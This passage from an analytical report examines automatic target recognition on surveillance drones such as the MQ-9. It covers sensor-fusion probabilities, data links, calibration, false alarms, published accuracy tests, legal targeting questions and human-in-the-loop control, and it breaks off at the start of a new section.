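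Suppose one vehicle in 200 in the district is a launcher, so the prior odds are 1:199. The camera software labels 80% of launchers as launchers, but also 4% of other vehicles, which gives a ratio of 20. The radar software does so for 60% of launchers and 6% of other vehicles, a ratio of 10. If both label the lorry a launcher and their errors are independent, the odds become

1/199 × 20 × 10 = 200/199,

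or a probability of about 50%. Two sensors that each look fairly reliable agree with each other, and the chance that they are right is still only even, because launchers are so rare.

If the errors are not independent, the result is much worse. A load of drainpipes is long, straight and metallic, so it may fool both the camera and the radar, as may a decoy that an enemy has built for that purpose. If such shared errors cut the joint likelihood ratio from 200 to 30, the odds are 30:199 and the probability is about 13%. The table shows both cases for 20,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers.

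| Errors of the two sensors | Launchers that get both labels | Other vehicles that get both labels | Chance that a vehicle with both labels is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| Partly shared | 48 | 318 | 13% |

Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the difference, because the individual error rates are the same in both rows. Testers have to run both sensors on the same vehicles, including difficult cases such as lorries carrying pipes, and count how often both are wrong at once. Otherwise, software that assumes the sensors' errors are independent will show a commander 50% when the true figure is 13%.

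Successive video frames raise the same problem. Thirty frames of the same drainpipes from the same angle are hardly more informative than one. If software treated each frame as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, three frames would raise the probability from 0.5% to almost 98% in a tenth of a second. Views from different sides are more useful, and a drone that can circle for hours can collect them.

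The prior probability that a vehicle is a launcher affects the result as much as the sensors do. If the lorry turns onto a busy road where only one vehicle in 2,000 is a launcher, the same two labels give about a 9% probability that it is one, even with independent errors. On a 40-hour flight, a prior set before take-off may become badly wrong as traffic changes, for example on a market day.

### What the aircraft sends

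Uncompressed 1080p video (1,920 × 1,080 pixels) at 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second comes to about 1.5 gigabits per second, far more than a drone's satellite link normally carries. Compression reduces this to a few megabits per second, mainly by sending only what changes from one frame to the next. A track can fit an object's identifying number, position, speed, heading and class, with estimates of the likely error, into one kilobit. An aircraft that updates 100 such tracks every second sends only 0.1 megabits per second.

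| Data | Rate | Total over 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed 1080p video | 1,493 Mbit/s | 26.9 terabytes |
| Compressed video, at 4 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s | 72 gigabytes |
| 100 tracks, at 1 kbit each per second | 0.1 Mbit/s | 1.8 gigabytes |
| One 50-kilobyte photograph every 10 seconds | 0.04 Mbit/s | 0.7 gigabytes |

Compression shrinks the video more than 370-fold, and sending tracks instead of the compressed video reduces the data by another factor of 40. With a good satellite link, a crew can receive both the tracks and the video. Sending tracks alone makes most sense when the link is poor or the aircraft has many sensors.

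Onboard processing also makes sense for wide-area cameras, which photograph tens of square kilometres at once. A billion-pixel camera taking two frames a second would produce 48 gigabits per second before compression. Randall and Maenner (2013), in *Standards for efficient employment of wide-area motion imagery (WAMI) sensors*, note that such a camera covers too much ground for people to monitor effectively, even if a link could carry all the data. The aircraft typically records everything but transmits only small windows of the scene, and the rest becomes available after landing.

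People have to write the rules for what the aircraft sends. Randall and Maenner describe "watch boxes" and "trip wires", areas and lines on the map where movement prompts the system to open a window. A Pentagon spokesman described a simpler rule to Defense Daily, under which the aircraft would send video only when something is in the frame, and not while the camera films empty desert. Both rules depend on the detector. Under the spokesman's rule, if the detector misses a man lying under a tree, the aircraft would treat the desert as empty and send no video.

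Standard formats let different armed forces read the results. Huckins's *Evolution of a Standard* explains that the NATO format for radar detections of moving vehicles can carry a lot of detail for targeting or less for general awareness. Video detections in a similar format can be sent with the video, so that the crew sees boxes drawn over the picture, or without it, according to ImpleoTV's *MISB 0903 Converter Library Version 2.0.7*. When the detections are sent without the video, the crew sees symbols on a map.

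### What a crew loses without the images

A crew that receives only tracks, without the video, can no longer check the software's labels. A symbol marked "launcher, 84%, heading north" looks the same whether the lorry is carrying launch tubes or drainpipes. The crew also misses anything the software has no category for, such as the driver stopping to pick up two children or men on the back waving a white cloth. An analyst watching the video could notice either without being told to look for it.

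Missing tracks are harder to interpret than wrong ones. If the map shows no people near the lorry, the street may be empty, people may be hidden under an awning, or the camera may have been pointing elsewhere. A map that also showed which areas the sensors covered, and when, would remove some of the doubt, but it still would not show people under the awning.

Stored imagery partly makes up for the loss of a live feed. Over a link of 0.1 megabits per second, a 10-second clip recorded at 4 megabits per second takes nearly seven minutes to send. A coarser version at an eighth of that data rate takes 50 seconds, and a 50-kilobyte photograph takes four seconds. The crew can also ask for older pictures, which a live feed offers only if someone has recorded it. If the aircraft filmed the lorry leaving the orchard an hour ago, a clip of men loading it may show what it is carrying.

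This works only if the aircraft keeps the imagery. The War Zone reports that Agile Condor, a computing pod for the Reaper, would discard "empty" imagery instead of forwarding it, but does not say whether the aircraft would keep a copy. There is little reason to delete ordinary video, since 40 hours of compressed footage fit on a cheap memory card, though wide-area cameras need far more storage. The footage also matters to anyone who later investigates an attack.

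The larger weakness of sending clips on request is that a crew will rarely ask about something it doesn't know is there. The aircraft can compensate by sending pictures that the detector did not choose, such as a photograph of the whole scene every 10 seconds, which uses less than half as much capacity as the 100 tracks. It can also send a random sample of the frames that the software judged empty, so that people can find out how often that judgment is wrong.

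Reducing the data an aircraft transmits without losing context is still an open research problem. In August 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited proposals for systems that would minimise what surveillance aircraft transmit over poor networks while preserving "critical context" (DARPA, 2026).

The legal duty to verify targets strengthens the case for sending images, because if a drone can send a photograph in four seconds, it is hard to argue that looking at it was not feasible.

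### Agile Condor

Agile Condor is a computing pod that the American company SRC developed for the Air Force Research Laboratory. It hangs under the aircraft and contains commercial processors in a rugged case. In a set of laboratory slides titled *Agile Condor*, Barnell and Raymond (2015) describe a drone that loses GPS and communications, then uses the pod's computers to recognise threats, navigate and continue its mission. They list "human-out-of-the-loop" operation as a benefit for continuing surveillance and surviving unexpected threats, not for attacking.

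Electrical power was a major constraint. Test equipment that the laboratory flew over Utah in July 2015 could do 18 trillion calculations a second and drew 1,400 watts. Barnell and Raymond planned a pod that would have roughly a quarter to half of that computing power and draw 400 to 500 watts. The aircraft's generator supplies all of the pod's electricity, and the pod's weight and drag shorten the flight.

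*High-Performance Computing (HPC) and Machine Learning Demonstrated in Flight Using Agile Condor®* (Stokes, Raymond and colleagues, 2018) reports flights of the Agile Condor pod in the summer of 2017 and in May 2018. The pod's computers processed photographs, video and radar data in flight and ran two machine-learning methods side by side for comparison. General Atomics then won a contract to put the pod on a Reaper. According to *Sensor Data Processing Payload to be Demonstrated to USAF* (Ball, 2019), the aim is a drone that searches a large area for predefined targets and uses its satellite link only when it has imagery or target locations to send.

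On 3 September 2020 GA-ASI, the General Atomics division that builds the MQ-9 Reaper, announced that the pod had flown on an MQ-9 from the company's test centre in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The company said the aircraft could identify objects autonomously with its camera turret and radar (GA-ASI, 2020). Its president called the pod "proof positive" that it could shorten the path from observation to action "accurately and effectively". The announcement did not include accuracy figures, the number of targets or the date of the flight.

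SRC (2021) later added, again without figures, that the software had detected, tracked and classified convoys and had significantly reduced the amount of data to transmit. SRC's data sheet *Agile Condor® High-Performance Embedded Computing* says that the pod can use one sensor's findings to direct another, and that it ensures "all data collected is reviewed quickly". Software does this review, so its value depends on how well the detector works.

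*Low Power Computing and Simultaneous Multi-Int processing* (Barnell and Cicotta, 2019) describes a laboratory's tests of low-power chips it was considering for use on aircraft. Using 5.5 watts, the chips classified 16,000 small sections of stored images a second, half from overhead photographs and half from radar. Accuracy on the photographs was 99%. The radar results and the detailed error figures were not available for public release.

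The test shows that image recognition need not take much power, but it is weak evidence of how well it would work on a drone in flight. Processing a full photograph took three seconds at 8,000 sections a second, or about 24,000 classifications. An error rate of 1% would mean about 240 mistakes per photograph. Without the detailed figures, nobody outside the programme can tell whether those mistakes would be missed vehicles, false alarms or something harmless.

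Later flight results may exist but be classified. A week after the 2020 announcement, Colonel Brad Boyd of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center told reporters that classified testing would follow over the next year and that no unclassified demonstrations were planned, Aviation Today reported. Secrecy makes sense because an enemy who knew what fooled the software could build better decoys, but it leaves the public relying on the manufacturers' claims about how well the pod works.

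### Smart Sensor

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's Smart Sensor project provided software for the same kind of work. Munoz, in *JAIC Smart Sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype*, reports that the centre worked on the algorithms and testing of Agile Condor. In November 2020 the centre gave General Atomics a $93.3 million contract to develop Smart Sensor further. GA-ASI (2020) described the goal as onboard AI that recognises objects from an uncrewed aircraft, steers its sensors and directs its flight.

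The most informative public account is from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that absorbed the centre. In April and May 2022, Air Force test pilots flew Smart Sensor on a government-owned MQ-9 for four weeks in the system's first independent test. CDAO (2022) describes Smart Sensor's core program, the "Brain", as able to control several sensors, draw inferences and report what it observes without analysts on the ground processing the data first. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory developed the Brain.

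Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the centre's former director, said the team met "most" of its technical objectives. CDAO published neither the objectives nor any error rates. Groen cautioned that this was a developmental test of whether the system worked as designed, not yet an operational test of whether ordinary crews could use it in realistic conditions. Colonel Nicole Ruff-Lehman, who ran the Air Force's MQ-9 programme office, said the aim was for operators to supervise the aircraft and take over when a complex problem arose, not to be replaced.

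Smart Sensor was next used in maritime operations, during a 90-day deployment for the US command in the Indo-Pacific in 2023. GA-ASI (2024) says the deployment demonstrated the system "successfully" but gives no measure of success. The same announcement reported a new $94.8 million contract with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2026. That date has passed, and neither the company nor the Pentagon appears to have published results. The two contracts show that the Pentagon thought the work worth continuing. This is some evidence in the system's favour, but the Pentagon may also have kept paying because the system was not yet good enough.

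### The Knox-5 order and other recent work

The Marine Corps also wants this kind of processing. In an April 2025 talk reported by DefenseScoop, Lieutenant Colonel Eric Duchene, who led work on the combat capabilities of the Corps's MQ-9As, described a planned smart sensor payload as "tactical edge, high-power compute processing". He said the Marines wanted to find, fix and track targets and pass the information to other forces. Finding, fixing and tracking are the first three of the six steps in an attack.

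On 6 January 2026, Ultra I&C (2026), an American supplier of military electronics, announced a contract for nine Knox-5 processors for Marine Corps drones. The company says the processors let operators run AI models and manage sensor data when the aircraft is cut off from the ground. It did not say which models the Marines would run or whether the order was part of the payload Duchene had described.

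The announcement calls the aircraft the MQ-9B, probably by mistake. Naval Aviation News' *Marine Corps Receives Final MQ-9A Reaper, Concluding Rapid Delivery Effort* (2025) reports that the Corps has 18 MQ-9As and will receive two more. If each aircraft takes one processor, nine processors would equip fewer than half of the 20 aircraft.

The Knox-5's network connection carries 100 gigabits per second, according to NextGen Defense, which is enough for more than 60 uncompressed 1080p video streams. The onboard computer can therefore analyze uncompressed video, while the crew often sees only a compressed version. This is an advantage of onboard processing because compression blurs the fine detail that may distinguish a launch tube from a drainpipe.

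Ultra I&C also advertises software updates in days instead of years. The Marines could then update the detector to recognize a new type of launcher soon after it appears. But an aircraft could also end up carrying a version of the detector that testers have not evaluated, and a change that improves recognition of launchers can worsen recognition of something else. Testers would have to repeat at least part of their work after each update, and the company has not said how they would do that within a few days.

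Other projects have published just as little about accuracy. *Enhanced Capabilities for the MQ-9* (Fowler) describes an Air National Guard assessment of three pods whose functions include identifying and tracking targets, but gives no results. In October 2026 General Atomics and Saab said that an MQ-9B carrying a Saab radar had detected, tracked and classified air and sea targets. Their account, relayed in *GA-ASI and Saab test airborne early warning system aboard MQ-9B* (Singsit, 2026), includes no error rates.

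General Atomics has also agreed to work with three Belgian companies on software for the MQ-9B's surveillance missions, including automated data analysis. Military Embedded Systems' *MQ-9B ISR software integration planned by General Atomics and Belgian companies* reported in July that the companies expected to demonstrate the software later in 2026.

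## Recognising an object and identifying a lawful target

Agile Condor, Smart Sensor and similar systems perform automatic target recognition, meaning their software detects and classifies objects in sensor data. Their makers have published no error rates from flights, so the best public evidence comes from researchers' tests of comparable software on collections of images. These tests measure how well software recognises objects, but whether an object is a lawful target often depends on facts that no sensor can measure.

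### Four questions about one lorry

A crew considering an attack on the lorry with the rocket launcher has four questions to answer. Detection establishes whether there is an object there rather than empty road. Classification establishes what kind of object it is, such as a bus, a cargo lorry or a rocket launcher. Identification establishes which particular object it is, for example the launcher that fired on the town last night and not another of the same model. The fourth question is legal, namely whether the crew may strike it now.

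A correct answer to one question does not guarantee a correct answer to the next. Software may find the lorry but mistake drainpipes for launch tubes. It may correctly classify a launcher that belongs to the attacker's own side. Even if it finds the right launcher, a school class may be walking past.

Crews can rarely identify a particular vehicle by its appearance alone. If a camera with a one-degree field of view is pointed at a lorry 8 km away, the picture covers about 140 metres, and each of the 1,920 pixels across it covers about 7 cm. A seven-metre lorry is then almost 100 pixels long, which is plenty for classification. Its number plate would be seven pixels wide and less than two high, even if it faced the camera. Crews therefore identify a vehicle mainly by following it from a known place or by matching it to signals, so an error in the track leads them to misidentify the vehicle.

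Some software also ranks what it finds. The War Zone reports that Agile Condor could help determine which potential targets are higher-priority threats. Such a ranking combines a vehicle's type with a judgement about danger, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous.

### How a model turns an image into a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A typical recognition model multiplies small groups of neighbouring numbers by stored weights and adds up the results. In the first layers, the sums are large where the image has an edge or a corner. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as wheels or a row of tubes, and the last layer produces one number for each class. During training, a program adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the model's errors on labelled images. The model learns to use whatever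 features separate the classes in those images, and these may not be features of the vehicle.

Radar images go through the same process, but each pixel's brightness represents the strength of the echo. Metal surfaces that meet at right angles reflect the pulse straight back, so a lorry looks like a cluster of bright dots with a shadow behind it. If the lorry turns, or the radar looks down more steeply, other corners reflect the pulse back. Even fairly small changes of angle can alter a vehicle's strongest reflections, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a 2025 survey.

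A function called softmax turns the raw outputs *z* into scores *p* between 0 and 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose the outputs are 4 for a rocket launcher, 2 for a cargo lorry and 0 for a bus. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 63, so the launcher's score is 54.6 ÷ 63, or 87%. The three scores always add up to 100%, even if the vehicle is a concrete pump and the model has no class for concrete pumps.

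### When a score is a probability

A score of 87% can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that when a detector is calibrated, its detections with a score of 0.8, for example, are correct about 80% of the time. Engineers can test this by collecting 1,000 detections with scores near 0.8 and counting how many are correct. Softmax does not guarantee good calibration, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer networks were less well calibrated than older ones even though they made fewer classification errors.

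A simple remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw outputs by the same number, which engineers choose using labelled images they kept out of training. If that number is 2, the outputs in the example become 2, 1 and 0, and the launcher's score falls from 87% to 67%. The classes stay in the same order, so the software makes as many mistakes as before, but with less extreme scores.

The correction works only in conditions like those in the images engineers used to make it. Suppose half the vehicles in those images were launchers, and a score of 87% meant an 87% chance that the vehicle was a launcher. The odds were then 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. In a district where one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, the same image gives odds of 6.7 to 199, a probability of about 3%.

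Weather changes the images themselves. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that software for labelling terrain in overhead images tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas. Recalibration solves only part of the problem. In driving research reviewed in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), it improved a detector's scores in fog, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

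*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that detectors give no confidence score to objects they miss. Ordinary detectors also do not give a probability that an area is empty, according to *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025). If the software reports "no people detected" just before an attack, the commander therefore does not know how likely it is that the area is empty.

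### False alarms on a long flight

Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles in a day, of which 20 are military. It flags 95% of the military vehicles (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the civilian ones (its specificity). It therefore flags 19 military vehicles and misses one, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,980 civilian vehicles. Only 19 of the roughly 119 vehicles it flags, about 16%, are military.

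The same software would do much better on a road full of military traffic:

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 200 | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |

In a laboratory test with 100 vehicles of each kind, the software would raise 95 correct alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms would be right. A manufacturer could truthfully report that figure to a crew, who could then find that five in six alarms are wrong when they use the software. For at least half the alarms to be right in the first row, the software could raise no more than one false alarm for every 525 civilian vehicles, a specificity of 99.8%.

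Longer flights produce more false alarms because the drone examines more vehicles. With the same traffic, a 40-hour flight would produce about 166 false alarms and 32 correct ones. The drone may also examine each vehicle several times. If the software raises an alarm when any one of five looks is positive, and its errors are independent, the false alarms in a day rise from 100 to 489. Requiring three positive looks out of five would cut them almost to zero on the same assumption. But this rule would probably not prevent a false alarm from a lorry full of drainpipes, which is likely to resemble a launcher in every look.

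Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only prompts a person to look, there are 119 alarms to check each day, or about one every 12 minutes. At three minutes each, this takes about six hours, far less than checking 10,000 vehicles would. A weapon that attacked after every alarm would hit about five civilian vehicles for each military one. Even a correct alarm shows only that a vehicle is military, and it could be an army ambulance, which the law protects.

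### Changes in terrain and viewpoint

A sensitivity or specificity measured in one place may not hold in another. For more than 25 years, the standard test for radar recognition has been MSTAR, an American collection of images of ten military vehicles, on which modern networks score about 99%. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows that this score is weak evidence of how well a network would perform elsewhere. Shaya trained and tested a network on images in which the vehicle was blanked out and only a narrow frame of ground around it remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could use the ground because MSTAR's training and test images share the same background.

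*ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a larger radar dataset of the same name, with 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of terrain. The paper compared ten recognition models, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| What changed | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of the images) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
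| Polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60° | 43.1% |
| Terrain: trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Direction: trained on one-sixth of the directions around the vehicle, tested on the rest | 29.0% |

Part of the drop in accuracy in new terrain comes from the networks' reliance on the background of the image. When Shaya removed the background, one network's accuracy in new terrain rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. A model that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem, and it relied on the background even more.

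The depression angle, at which the radar points down at the vehicle, changes as a drone approaches. For a drone at 6,000 metres, it is 15° when the vehicle is 22 km away and 30° at 10 km. Shaya found that accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest angle in the training data differed by 15°, 39% when it differed by 30° and 26% when it differed by 45°. A drone that can circle for hours can partly compensate by waiting for a view that resembles the training images, but its software would have to hold off classifying the vehicle until then.

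Gaps in the training library cause a different error. Shaya gave a network images of most vehicles at the test angle but left out a few, and the network mistook most images of those few for vehicles it had seen at that angle. With a 45° gap between training and test angles, it recognised the missing vehicles only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. If a library holds images of many military vehicles but few local lorries, the network could misidentify a local lorry as a launcher in the same way.

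Armed forces can fill such gaps with simulated images, but tests may overstate how well this works. The simulated radar images in SAMPLE, a public dataset that pairs them with real ones, were made using detailed information about the exact vehicles measured for the real images. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that a force is unlikely to have such information in an actual operation.

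### Small objects, camouflage and weather

Camera images raise similar problems. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on unpublished footage of people, cars and military vehicles. They measured average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. On aerial footage, the best model scored 27.1% after extra training on civilian drone images. No model scored above 10% on small objects in aerial footage when the test required more exact outlines. Small objects were those covering an area of less than 32 × 32 pixels, which at 7 cm per pixel includes anyone on foot.

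These figures are not error rates for a military system. None of the detectors had been trained on military images, all the aerial footage came from one French site, and some detections scored lower only because the outline left out a tank's gun barrel. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. They also merged tanks, vans and cars into one class, so a person would still have to judge whether a vehicle was a threat.

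Better training can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. Its average precision was 86.6% on uncamouflaged vehicles but 56.8% on vehicles under branches, nets or camouflage covers. The camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible in the photographs, which were mostly close-ups from the ground, and the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Using an image generator to add camouflage to some training pictures raised average precision on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9% with no loss on uncamouflaged ones, but this method works only for changes that someone has foreseen.

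van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered parts of vehicle photographs with grey shapes. With about 80% of the picture covered, one model lost 21.6 percentage points of accuracy behind broad bars and 60.2 points behind thin streaks that imitated rain. They also gave another model extra training on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. In simulated snow, however, the share of that accuracy it kept, averaged over all amounts of snow, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying the two gives an average accuracy in snow of 30% before the training and 32% after it. A buyer who knew only the clear-picture scores would expect a far better system and get almost no improvement in snow.

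None of these studies tested the software on decoys, which are a harder test than rain because their builders deliberately copy whatever the software measures. A wooden launcher with a heater inside may match a real one in shape and warmth, and training the software on more images of real launchers may not help it tell them apart.

### Five test cases

An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, the set of characteristics that it treats as indicating a target. Examples from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) include the shape, heat, radar signature and speed of a military vehicle. Such measurements vary greatly in how much they reveal about an object's legal status.

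| Case | What sensors can measure | What depends on conduct, intent or context |
|---|---|---|
| Warship | length, outline, speed, radar emissions | which state it belongs to; whether it has surrendered; whether civilian vessels are alongside |
| Mobile air-defence radar | pulse pattern, position, shape | who operates it; who is nearby; what destroying it now would achieve |
| Pickup truck | shape, heat, speed, perhaps a gun on the back | who is using it and for what; whether that use has ended |
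| Armed man in civilian clothes | outline, movement, perhaps a long object | whether he is a fighter, a guard or a farmer; whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting |
| Surrendering or wounded fighter | posture, movement, perhaps a dropped weapon | whether he means to surrender; whether he can still fight |

A warship is a military objective by its nature, and few civilian objects resemble one. Two navies may use the same class of ship, so sensor data may not show which navy a ship belongs to. A commander can remove much of that doubt by limiting attacks to an area of sea where only the enemy operates.

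The pulse pattern of an air-defence radar can identify the type of radar more reliably than a picture can, but it does not show whether there is a block of flats next door. A weapon that homes in on the signal can therefore meet the requirement to attack only military objectives and still cause disproportionate harm to civilians.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision.

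Whether a pickup truck is a lawful target depends on how it is being used. Even a classifier that identified every pickup truck correctly would give the same label to one carrying fighters and one carrying vegetables. A machine gun mounted on the back is better evidence that it is a lawful target, but fighters may have abandoned the truck, or it may belong to the police.

The armed man's weapon is hard to identify. At 7 cm per pixel, a metre-long rifle appears about 14 pixels long and less than one pixel wide, and so does a garden tool. A sharper camera could tell them apart, but a rifle does not show that he is taking a direct part in the fighting, because guards and farmers carry rifles in many places. To automate that legal test, engineers would need a measurable substitute, such as "carries a rifle within 200 metres of a firing position". A shepherd could meet that criterion without taking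 a direct part in the fighting. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, discusses translating legal tests in this way for use with AI.

Surrender protects a fighter only if he has clearly expressed the intention to surrender, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) sets out. Software could learn to recognise raised hands, but a man lying still may be wounded, asleep or aiming a rifle, and all three look much the same in infrared. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, calls recognising surrender a hard problem for robots and starts with perception. A drone at 6,000 metres faces a further difficulty, since a fighter who does not know it is there has no reason to signal to it.

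The ICRC (2022) wants to rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and suggests limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. These limits would exclude the pickup truck and both fighters as targets.

### Pattern-of-life inference

A drone that stays overhead for days can record behaviour as well as appearance. Pattern-of-life analysis draws conclusions from who usually goes where, when and with whom. Software can turn tracks into a list of stops, times and meetings, then flag whatever departs from the usual pattern or matches a suspicious one. It might flag a car that stops at a known weapons store and then at the houses of two suspected fighters.

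Days of footage can protect civilians by showing that a street empties at noon, or that a family sleeps in the workshop a commander wants to bomb. Using the footage to decide who is a fighter is riskier, because most behaviour has several explanations. A doctor, a mechanic and a baker may each deal with every fighter in a district, so a chart of contacts would place them at the centre of the group.

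With enough traffic, some innocent people will match any pattern by chance. If one innocent driver in 1,000 makes the suspicious series of stops, 10 in 10,000 will. Tracking errors can also combine two people's movements into one track. If software has to find a car again after each bridge or car park, and picks the right car 95% of the time, the chance that it is still following the original car after 14 such attempts is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%.

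Suspicion affects how people interpret what they see next. Before the American strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, the people watching mistook water containers for explosives. People who need water very commonly load containers into cars, so this should have been treated as weak evidence of a threat.

Mistakes of this kind can also be hard to discover. If an attack kills the driver, nobody can see what he would have done next, and unless someone investigates on the ground, the records may still list him as a fighter. Engineers who trained software on those records would train it to make the same mistake.

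### Comparing people and software fairly

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the objection that autonomous weapons cannot recognise the subtle cues that distinguish civilians from combatants, or active combatants from those trying to surrender. An error rate for the software means little until it is compared with that of people, who misread the same images. A sensor operator cannot see a rifle that the camera failed to resolve, and operators get tired, which software does not. These human limits do not show that software is as good as a crew, because a crew can also ask for another angle, telephone someone who knows the village or remember that it is a holiday.

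A fair comparison would test trained crews alone, software alone, and crews using the software, all on the same missions. Each would need the information available in practice, because testing people on single cropped photographs would understate what a crew can do. The missions would need a realistic share of civilians, plus difficult cases such as pipes, decoys and bad weather, with separate results for each. Testers would have to establish what each object was from evidence other than the crew's report. They would also have to count missed targets and false alarms separately, because a crew or program that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms but would miss every target.

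The joint error rate needs its own test because it depends on whether people and software make the same mistakes. Suppose a crew checks the 119 alarms from the earlier example and rejects 90% of the false ones, along with 10% of the correct ones. About 17 correct and 10 false alarms remain, so 63% are right. If the crew rejects only half the false ones, because the same drainpipes fool them or because they accept alarms too readily, 50 false alarms remain and only about 26% are right. In either case, checking the alarms does not recover the military vehicle that the software missed.

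To show with 95% confidence that software raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 civilian vehicles, such a test would have to include about 3,000 different vehicles and produce no false alarms. Repeated frames of one lorry would not count, and snow, darkness and each new type of terrain would need their own 3,000 vehicles. Testers can film that many lorries, but they cannot collect thousands of real surrenders filmed from 6,000 metres. Volunteers who raise their hands on a training ground are a poor substitute for frightened people in a battle.

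## How much targeting autonomy is compatible with meaningful human control

An air force can't determine whether its crews are deciding anything just by measuring how often they and their software pick the wrong vehicle, since even a crew that approved every alarm without looking would have an error rate. Soldiers and diplomats usually describe the human role in an attack by saying where a person stands relative to a "loop" or by putting the weapon in a class. Both methods describe how a force has arranged its controls, but meaningful human control also depends on what the person at those controls knows and has time to consider.

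### Human in, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that leads to an attack. When a human is in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. When a human is on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is active, perhaps because the link is down or the attack happens too fast.

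The difference between having a person in the loop and on the loop matters most when that person fails to respond. The software in the earlier example flags about 119 vehicles in a day, 100 of them civilian. Suppose the crew fails to respond to 5% of these alerts, because the picture froze or two alerts came at once. With a person in the loop, the aircraft needs approval to attack, so about one military vehicle gets away. With a person on the loop, the aircraft attacks unless someone objects, so it hits that vehicle and about five civilian ones.

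### The American weapon classes

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. The White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive in 2026.

A semi-autonomous weapon system should attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon, as long as the operator still decides what to attack. An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets by itself once activated. It is operator-supervised if its design also lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised ones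 with having a human on the loop.

Whether a drone is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a particular model of tank. A drone ordered to attack the lorry that left the orchard is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack any lorry carrying launch tubes is autonomous, even if it runs the same software and destroys the same lorry.

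The 2012 directive referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the current directive drops the word "human", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

### Why the labels settle so little

A weapon's class can depend on how a force uses it. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. A new order to the operators could change the Altius's class without changing the drone. Outsiders may not be able to tell which class applies. Analysts have called the Turkish Kargu-2 autonomous because of how Libyan government forces reportedly used it against convoys and retreating troops, but its manufacturer disputes this.

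A person in the loop may contribute nothing to the decision to fire. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information. By contrast, a commander who sends a cruise missile to a bridge is out of the loop for the whole flight, but may know the bridge, its usual traffic at that hour and the size of the blast very well.

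The labels also imply that partial automation is safe. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark told a British parliamentary committee that people sometimes defend a weapon because it is not "fully autonomous", even though automating only some of its functions could reduce human control too far. If a drone's software finds, tracks and identifies a lorry, ranks it as a target and proposes the aim point, the crew decides only whether to strike, and everything they know about the lorry comes from the software.

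### From Article 36 to the Red Cross

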